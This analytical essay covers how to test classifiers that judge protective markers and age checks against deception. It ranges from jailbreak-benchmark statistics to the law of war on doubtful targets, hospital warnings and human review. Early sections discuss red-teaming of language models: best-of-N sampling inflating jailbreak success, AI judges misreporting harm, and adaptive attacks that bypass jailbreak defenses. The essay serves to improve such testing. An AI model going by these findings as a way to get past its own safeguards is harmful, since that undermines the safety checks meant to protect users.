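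Without such a description, attack success rates can mislead. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine tests of *jailbreaks*, prompts that get an AI model to comply with a request it should refuse. One research team had reported that its jailbreak worked for 89% of harmful requests and a rival method for 31%. But the team picked the most promising of 392 responses for its own method and allowed the rival only one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 responses is 98%.

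Chouldechova and colleagues sent an older model plain harmful requests, without any jailbreak, 50 times each. With the model's randomness turned up, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison had scored 88%, although the judging was not identical. Much of the jailbreak's apparent effect could have come from repeated attempts.

The plan also has to define success and say who judges it. On a test range, the laboratory knows which vehicles are trucks. In tests of chatbots, another AI model often decides whether a response was harmful. If α is the true success rate, and the judge correctly counts a share s of the successes and wrongly counts a share w of the failures, the expected reported rate is

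sα + w(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems both succeed half the time and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. The reported success rates nevertheless differ, at 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. For the second system, the judge would count 90% of successful attacks (s) and 30% of failed attacks (w) as successes. A laboratory can correct for this by having people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each system.

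The test cases need checking too. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of ten requests about political activities that a published test treated as forbidden would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied. Counting compliance with the others as failure can make a model look less safe than it is. Testing an exemption classifier on obvious trucks would have the opposite effect, because the cases are too easy.

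The next step is to design attacks against the specific defense being tested. The adaptive attack on dummy classes described earlier halved a network's measured accuracy, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also bypass defenses against jailbreaks. The attack team should therefore know how the defense works, have time to revise its methods, and preferably not include the people who built the defense. A team that is allowed to repaint a whole truck but does no better than one limited to adding a single sticker has probably not found the best attack.

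Testers should report the result for every type of attack, with the worst type next to the average. But a small test can exaggerate the worst type's success rate. Suppose ten types all succeed 10% of the time and testers try each one 20 times. There is a 76% chance that at least one type will succeed four times or more, and so appear to work at least 20% of the time. Testing the apparent worst type again, with new trials, will show whether it is really worse than the others.

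Averaging over people or vehicles can obscure large differences in error rates, just as averaging over attacks can. In the August 2025 edition of NIST's age estimation results, one Innovatrics program estimated 4.8% of seventeen-year-olds to be 25 or over, averaged across sexes and regions of birth. The rate was about 17% for girls born in East Africa and zero for boys born in Eastern Europe. The program made the same error for only 0.7% of fourteen-year-olds, so including more of them in a test could improve the result without any change to the program. According to *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026), the ranking of programs changes with demographics, image resolution, the threshold and the weight given to each age.

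A disguise could widen or narrow these gaps, so testers also have to measure each group's rates under attack. For ambulances, the groups might be army vehicles, civilian ambulances and the unmarked vans that volunteers use.

Finally, the laboratory should test the whole system with real objects. Paint looks different in rain and at dusk, and a picture file has no temperature for an infrared sensor to detect. A system that compares many video frames may withstand an edited picture that fools its classifier, as with the commercial cars that resisted most attacks on traffic signs. But the system can be weaker than its classifier if an attacker can bypass the camera. ISO/IEC caution that recordings made for one system may not suit another with different sensors, and that even small changes to hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless.

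The laboratory has to repeat the test when the system changes. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends repeated testing for AI applications, especially after a structural revision, and notes that an attack success rate applies to one session and may not be reproducible. ISO/IEC similarly say that results may not be reproducible across laboratories. A more experienced tester may get a higher success rate with the same kind of mask.

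### What a clean result proves

Suppose the laboratory drives 300 disguised trucks past the weapon and the weapon recognizes every one as a truck. If its true failure rate were q, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. For q = 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher rate would make that even less likely, so the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%.

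If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 attacks therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The pass/fail test proposed for American targeting software would need a similar number of scenes. With 36 scenes and no failures, the true failure rate could still be 8%.

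The trials have to be independent. Three hundred video frames of one truck on one afternoon are closer to one trial than to three hundred, because the conditions that helped the weapon recognize the truck in the first frame were probably still present in the last.

The limit also applies only to the attacks that the laboratory sampled. If all 300 trucks had false canvas covers, the result doesn't apply to trucks with a computed pattern. If the laboratory instead tried ten kinds of disguise 30 times each, it can put the average failure rate across that mix at no more than 1%, but the limit for any one kind is about 9.5%, and an enemy will use the kind that works best. No number of trials covers a disguise that nobody has thought of. ISO/IEC note that testers could easily define tens of thousands of kinds of fake fingerprint from current materials, and that the measured error rates wouldn't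 carry over to new materials.

A classifier's small failure rate is more serious when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each try independently has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of n tries works is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14% for three tries and 64% for 20.

| Chance of success per try | 3 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 14% | 64% | 99% |

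A classifier that makes no errors in 300 trials could still have a failure rate of 1%, which is enough to let in most attackers who can try 100 times. A website can limit the number of attempts, but an army usually can't, because the enemy decides how many trucks to send.

The average success rate doesn't show whether repeated tries are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose a disguise always works for 5% of teenagers and never for the rest. The average success rate is 5%, and after 20 tries each, still only 5% of the teenagers have gotten through. If every teenager instead has an independent 5% chance on each try, the average is the same, but about 64% get through at least once in 20 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in language models. Over most of the range they tested, making a model's responses more random barely changed the average success rate per try,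 but it gave more requests a small chance of succeeding, so many more succeeded at least once in 49 tries. Testers should therefore let the same people or vehicles try repeatedly, up to the limit in the plan.

### Cost to spoof

A success rate leaves out how much the attacker had to spend. The earlier condition for faking to pay was bG > K + S. Dividing both sides by b, the chance of being believed, gives

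G > (K + S) / b.

The right-hand side is the average cost of one successful fake, called the *cost to spoof*. If each attempt at a disguise costs 4 units, including the expected penalty, and 40% of attempts work, a success costs 10 units on average. The trucks in the earlier example gained 10 units each, so the disguise would gain them nothing on average. Unlike a success rate, the cost to spoof can be compared directly with what the attacker would gain from a success.

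The same calculation works for concealment. Shen and colleagues estimate that a fake beard, hair dye, makeup and wrinkle cream would cost a teenager less than $30 and take under ten minutes to apply. The beard is reusable, so a second try costs almost nothing. An attack that replaces the camera's signal may require $20,000 of programming work, but if 10,000 teenagers use the program, that comes to $2 each. Testers should report the cost of the first success separately from the cost of later ones.

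Attacks require more than money. ISO/IEC define *attack potential* as a measure of an attacker's capability, given their knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation. A laboratory can report the classifier's worst error rate at each level of attack potential. For example, attacks that any teenager could carry out might succeed 5% of the time, and attacks that need an engineer 60%. The owner of a children's game and the owner of a weapon could then each look at the level that matches the attackers they expect.

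The measure's main weakness is that testers can only report the cheapest attack they found. The true cost may be lower, and it can drop suddenly and sharply when someone publishes a free tool. The measure is also little help in assessing an adversary who would spend almost anything on a single success.

### Should testers publish their test sets?

Attackers could practice on a published set of test cases, and developers could train their systems on it, which would inflate later scores. But if testers keep everything secret, outsiders can't find mistakes such as the political requests that broke no rule.

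NIST publishes its methods and results but keeps its pictures private. Developers send in finished software, which NIST runs on its own computers. Hanaoka and colleagues say the evaluation uses no public collections and is "very difficult to game." NIST says each developer can submit only once every four months, which makes it harder to work out the hidden pictures from a long series of scores. But everyone else has to trust NIST's choice of pictures, and visa pictures and mugshots may not represent the selfies a website receives.

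The objection to publication is stronger for some material than for other material. Ordinary ambulance pictures would teach an enemy very little, but a pattern that makes a particular weapon hold fire could be used the same day. Testers can publish the description of the adversary, the types of attack, the counts and the results for each group, and give the working patterns only to the developer and the people responsible for fixing the system.

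Whether to publish the test set also depends on whether attackers can practice without it. Anyone can try an age check at home, so hiding the test cases gives a website little protection and deprives parents and regulators of useful evidence. An enemy has far fewer chances to practice against a weapon, and may lose a truck and its crew in each failed attempt. The case for keeping some test material secret is therefore stronger for weapons, provided that people outside the company that built the weapon can still examine that material.

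## Acting when a marker is in doubt

An army can test how often its classifier errs, but those tests can't establish whether it is wrong about a particular convoy. The law of war has rules for this kind of doubt, and they allow options besides sparing or striking.

### What the law presumes

Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, attackers must consider a person a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Under Article 52, if there is doubt about whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, school or place of worship, is contributing to military action, attackers must presume that it isn't.

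Nasu and Watts (2023), in *2023 DoD Manual Revision – The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, read the presumption of civilian use in Article 52 as excluding objects that aren't ordinarily reserved for civilian use, such as means of transport. On that reading, attackers who are unsure about an ordinary truck don't have to presume that it is civilian, but they must still presume that the driver is.

Engineers can't take a threshold from the treaty, because neither article says how much doubt is enough. Even a classifier's score of 0.93 leaves some doubt. The United Kingdom applies the rule only to "substantial doubt", while Norway's manual has attackers weigh the doubt against the consequences of not attacking, much like the expected-harm threshold. William Boothby, the lawyer who wrote about "parries", agrees in *2023 DoD Manual Revision – A Commentary on the Amendments* (2023) that some doubt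 doesn't necessarily rule out an attack. The attacker needs an honest belief based on the available information, and speculation isn't enough.

The United States, which hasn't joined the Protocol, rejected any such presumption in its 2015 military manual. The concern was that fighters would exploit it, a version of the compliance paradox. According to Lawfare, an Army legal deskbook also denied that the law contains such a presumption for objects. In 2023 the Defense Department reversed its position, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Nasu and Watts object that this goes further than the Protocol, because the new wording isn't limited to cases of doubt. They consider it unsettled whether customary law contains a presumption at all.

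The worry about exploitation has some force, but a presumption is only a starting point, and attackers can still look for more evidence.

### Verifying the actual target

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that this duty concerns the actual person or object under attack, not a category. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't establish that a vehicle detected by a sensor is a rocket launcher and not a truck.

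An army therefore can't finish verifying targets by the time it launches a weapon that will choose its own targets within a category. Sari contrasts this with the ICRC's position, which suggests that the operator must finish verifying before launch. If Sari is right, a detector for protective signs can be part of the verification, since a red cross may come into view only after launch. Under the ICRC's position, armies may use such weapons only where the operator can verify the targets in advance.

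According to Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, a precaution is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage it causes. For example, a slower method might halve the number of civilians wrongly labeled as targets. If 20 of every 100 proposed targets are civilians, the method would spare 10 of them. If only one in 100 is a civilian, it would spare one for every 200 proposals. The law could require the method in the first case and not in the second. An army that hasn't measured its error rate can't make this comparison, so Wolf treats measuring it as a precaution in itself.

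### Warning a hospital

Hospitals have stronger protection than ordinary civilian buildings. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, a civilian hospital can lose its protection only if someone uses it to harm the enemy, outside its humanitarian duties. Even then, it loses protection only if the misuse continues after the enemy has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate.

*Reaffirming IHL's specific protection of hospitals* (Rao and Breitegger, 2025) lists firing positions, ammunition stores and observation posts as examples of misuse. But medical staff may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, sentries may guard the building, and wounded fighters may be inside, along with rifles the staff have taken from them. A classifier that detects a rifle at a hospital has therefore not shown that the hospital is being misused.

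The warning gives up surprise, but it lets staff move patients and gives the people misusing the hospital a chance to stop. The attacker may also discover that the accusation was wrong. If the misuse stops, attacking the hospital is forbidden. Rao and Breitegger hold that military necessity never excuses an attacker from giving the warning. In *The Legal Protection of Hospitals during Armed Conflict* (2023), law professor Michael Schmitt sees exceptions for extreme cases, such as when troops come under fire and must defend themselves instantly. The US manual agrees with Schmitt.

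Outside such emergencies, a weapon that detects a rocket launcher on a hospital roof can't lawfully go straight from detection to attack. Someone has to give the warning, wait and check again. Even then, the building must qualify as a military objective, and the expected harm to patients must not be excessive.

Rao and Breitegger also argue that a hospital should be able to regain its protection once the misuse ends, although repeated misuse may make the enemy harder to convince. A database entry that marks a hospital as unprotected should therefore have an expiry date. Without one, the entry can become as outdated as the record that labeled the school in Minab a military site.

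### Real ambulances after false ones

When fighters misuse one hospital or ambulance, other hospitals and ambulances keep their protection. Schmitt cites the ICRC's commentary, under which an enemy's misuse doesn't release attackers from their own duties. But he also considers past misuse relevant to whether an attacker's suspicion was reasonable.

These positions are compatible, because past misuse lowers the probability p that a marker is genuine without reducing it to zero. Suppose an army once believed that 99% of ambulances were genuine and, after a series of abuses, believes that 70% are. Honoring the marker still does less harm on average than ignoring it, unless wrongly exempting a fake ambulance is more than about 2.3 times as bad as failing to exempt a genuine one.

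Suspicion can get real medics killed. On March 23, 2025, Israeli troops in Rafah, in the Gaza Strip, killed eight Red Crescent medics, six civil defense workers and a UN employee. JURIST's *Israel concludes operational errors but no planned killing of 15 Palestinian medics* reports that the Israeli military's inquiry described a "widespread threat" to the troops from Hamas's use of medical infrastructure. Soldiers had fired on a vehicle they believed belonged to Hamas. According to Al-Monitor (2025), when a fire truck and ambulances arrived about an hour later, a deputy battalion commander concluded that Hamas had sent them to help and ordered his troops to fire.

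The inquiry blamed poor night visibility, finding that the officer couldn't see the ambulances from his position and took the fire engine for an ordinary truck, according to The Times of Israel's *Investigation finds no evidence rescue workers were executed*. But video from the scene shows the ambulances with their lights flashing, CBS News reports. The head of the Palestinian Red Crescent said the men were "targeted at close range", according to PBS's *Israeli probe finds professional failures in its military’s killings*. That claim is hard to reconcile with a mistake about distant vehicles. By the military's own account, an officer who expected Hamas to use such vehicles gave the order without seeing them clearly.

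### Between sparing and striking

An officer in that position may have other options, such as inspecting the convoy. Suppose a convoy has a 50% chance of being medical, the harm of attacking a medical convoy (M) is 20, and the harm of letting a fake one through (F) is 5. Attacking then has an expected harm of 10, and letting the convoy through has an expected harm of 2.5. If soldiers can stop it and look inside with an expected harm of 1, counting delays to patients and the risk to themselves, inspection is better than either. If the convoy is 99% likely to be medical, letting it through has an expected harm of only 0.05, so inspecting it would do more harm than letting it through.

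Each way of reducing doubt has its own weakness.

| Response | What it can reveal | What an adversary can do |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and watch | Whether the convoy keeps behaving like a medical one | Use the delay to get closer |
| Use another sensor | A warm gun barrel under canvas | Insulate the barrel |
| Query a registry | Whether an authority issued the marker | Move a valid tag to an armed truck |
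| Ask a person | Facts the software lacks, such as a hospital's schedule | Deceive the person too |
| Stop and search | What is inside | Attack the searchers |

An army can also search a hospital. Schmitt notes that the ICRC's commentary accepts temporary entry into a medical unit to verify that nobody is using it for military purposes. These options depend partly on what equipment an army has bought, because a drone that can circle for an hour leaves time for a phone call, while a missile seconds from impact does not.

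Most decisions online are reversible. A site can put a user of uncertain age in its teen version and let adults appeal, as ChatGPT does. A platform can put a clip that may not show real surgery behind a warning screen until a moderator has watched it. For a children's chat room, the cautious default is to keep out visitors who may not be children.

Appeals correct errors in only one direction, because only people who lose from a decision complain. An adult stuck in the teen version will appeal, and so will a surgeon whose teaching video is removed. But a fifteen-year-old in the adult version won't appeal, nor will a propagandist whose clip stays up as news. To find the errors that nobody reports, a platform has to review a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

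### When two signs count as one

A second sensor or a registry helps only if it adds new evidence. The *likelihood ratio* of a sign is the probability that a genuine member of the protected category shows it divided by the probability that an impostor does. Multiplying the odds that a vehicle is genuine by this ratio gives the odds after observing the sign. If two signs are independent among both genuine members and impostors, their ratios multiply.

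Suppose a region has 100 ambulances and 4,000 armed trucks. Every ambulance transmits a medical code and drives like an ambulance. Among the trucks, 10% transmit the code, so the code has a likelihood ratio of 10. Another sign is driving behavior, and 12.5% of the trucks drive like ambulances, so this sign has a ratio of 8. If the two signs are independent, 1.25% of the trucks, or 50, show both. The combined ratio is 80, and a vehicle with both signs has a 67% chance of being an ambulance (100 out of 150).

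Now suppose the enemy trains the drivers of all 400 trucks with fake transmitters to drive like ambulance drivers. The combined ratio is then only 10, and the chance of an ambulance is 20% (100 out of 500), the same as with the code alone. With M = 20 and F = 10, the threshold for honoring the marker is 33%, so an army that multiplied the ratios would wrongly honor it.

A weaker sign would help more if the enemy couldn't fake it along with the others. Soldiers might call a hospital dispatcher they already know, who confirms every ambulance and is tricked into confirming 20% of the trucks, whatever other signs those trucks show. That check has a ratio of only 5, but it cuts the 400 trucks to 80 and raises the chance of an ambulance to 56%. Designers should ask how hard each sign would be to fake for an enemy who already fakes the others. The convoy in the Lieber Institute's scenario had the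 right codes, movements and signatures, but one adversary had arranged all three. At an age check, an older brother can supply an adult's face, ID and account together.

Signs can also depend on each other when no adversary is manipulating them. Wolf describes how software can combine many weak signs into one probability that a person is a fighter. Signs mentioned in media reports on Israeli targeting include frequent changes of phone and address. A civilian may change both because they fled bombing, so a system that treated the two changes as independent would overstate the evidence against that person.

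### Should a person decide?

Many people would leave doubtful cases to a human. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) makes much of the case for this, although it covers software that advises on attacks, not autonomous weapons. The argument can be put in four steps:

1. The law requires judgments that depend on context, such as whether expected civilian harm is excessive.
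2. AI systems offer statistical inferences, which can be wrong in ways their users can't see.
3. A person with enough time, information and training can make these judgments and catch some of the errors.
4. Therefore a person should decide doubtful cases.

The first premise is strong for weighing civilian harm but weaker for recognizing a red cross, which is mostly perception. The attacks on classifiers described earlier support the second premise. The third is the most doubtful because it depends on conditions that armies often don't meet.

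People misidentify targets even without software. Human error caused the vast majority of the 2,000 incidents of civilian harm discussed earlier, and the Rafah inquiry blamed an officer's perception. Software can also leave people less time to decide. Human Rights Watch cites Project ASGARD, a British prototype that its backers said cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. The group also warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a machine's answer, but reports no experiment measuring the size of the effect. In the Minab review, people involved said some staff had trusted the Maven software too much.

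An extreme example comes from *+972 Magazine*'s disputed account of Lavender, an Israeli system that rated how likely residents of Gaza were to be militants. Wolf recounts the magazine's claim that operators checked only whether each proposed target was male. A reviewer's value depends on how many errors they catch. If software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors leaves 20. One who catches 10% leaves 90, and the records will still show that a human approved every attack. Sari notes that such rubber-stamping could even keep a weapon outside some proposed definitions of an autonomous weapon.

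Human Rights Watch argues that an army can't create time pressure by choosing a fast system and then use that pressure to excuse skipped checks. The argument is persuasive for planned attacks, where the army sets the pace, but less so for defense against an incoming missile. Boothby thinks the law requires an army to train its people against cognitive biases if it knows that these biases lead to misidentification and that training reduces them, whereas the US manual treats such training as optional.

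*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies to critics who want to prohibit autonomous weapons because the weapons can't reliably distinguish military targets from civilian ones. It argues that the law mainly regulates how armies use weapons, and that a risk of hitting the wrong object doesn't make a weapon unlawful. For example, using an anti-tank weapon that might mistake construction vehicles for tanks could be unlawful near a building site but might not be in an empty desert. The law also judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, so a pilot doesn't have to notice everything that a soldier in a trench would.

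This is a good argument against a blanket ban, but it doesn't establish that software should decide doubtful cases, because a weapon that is lawful in the desert may still need supervision in a town. Judging an army by the information it had could also reward it for buying weapons with poor sensors. Human Rights Watch's point about time applies here too, since an army shouldn't be able to excuse an error with ignorance it chose. Comparing the weapons' average error rates with those of human gunners is fair, but it leaves out tricks that an enemy can repeat against a whole fleet.

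A narrower rule avoids some of these problems. Software could spare a marked object by itself, as the weapons that abort on seeing an emblem do, but only a person could authorize an attack on one. If 30 of 1,000 vehicles a day have a marker, one officer could review them all in five hours, at ten minutes each. This rule wouldn't have saved the defenders in the Lieber Institute's scenario, where the error was to hold fire. An officer should therefore also review any marked vehicle that comes close enough to kill the defenders, even if the software would spare it.

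### Logs, penalties and the problem of proof

Later punishment depends on what investigators can prove, so for each doubtful case a system should record the sensor data, the classifier's version, its scores and threshold, any reply from a registry, who made the decision, and how long they took. This log can help convict someone who faked a marker or expose an attacker who ignored a real one.

A log is weaker evidence if only the army that fired has it. After the Rafah killings, Israel at first claimed that the medics' vehicles had no emergency signals on. It backtracked after video from a dead medic's phone contradicted the claim. According to Airwars, the military dismissed the deputy commander for inaccurate reporting but didn't admit wrongdoing over the killings.

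Armies also have reasons for secrecy. Schmitt argues that Israel has no legal duty to publish the evidence behind its attacks on hospitals, since doing so could expose informants and technical capabilities. But Rao and Breitegger point out that claims that a hospital is being misused are easy to make and hard to refute. An army could reduce this tension between secrecy and accountability by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its log right after an attack and showing the log itself to a court later. If anyone changed the log in the meantime, it would no longer match the fingerprint. The method can't reveal whether someone falsified the log before taking the fingerprint.

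People also have to review the logs. The US military launched a program to reduce civilian harm in 2022, and the Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) found that by October 2026 the military had not accounted for dozens of people harmed in 2025. The program may partly return, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program* (Rose and Allam, 2026).

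Ireland's *Geneva Conventions (Amendment) Act, 1998* allows up to 14 years in prison for certain grave breaches of the Conventions or the Protocol, and up to 10 for failing in a duty to prevent one. But the expected penalty S also depends on the chance of conviction. At 1%, a 14-year sentence amounts to an expected penalty of about seven weeks. Raising the chance to 10% would increase S tenfold, which a longer sentence could not do because 140 years exceeds a human lifetime.

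That chance stays low because such attacks are hard to attribute. An unmanned convoy leaves no driver to question, and its transmitters may have been stolen. A third party could also stage the attack to discredit one side's ambulances. Even if investigators identify the army responsible, a criminal court needs a particular defendant and proof of intent, and the defendant may blame a learning system.

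Administrative penalties, such as an authority revoking a digital certificate or a platform closing an account, require less proof but can punish the wrong people. If an enemy captures five ambulances and uses their tags, revoking the whole ambulance service's certificate would leave its real crews without a valid marker, so the authority should cancel only the five tags.
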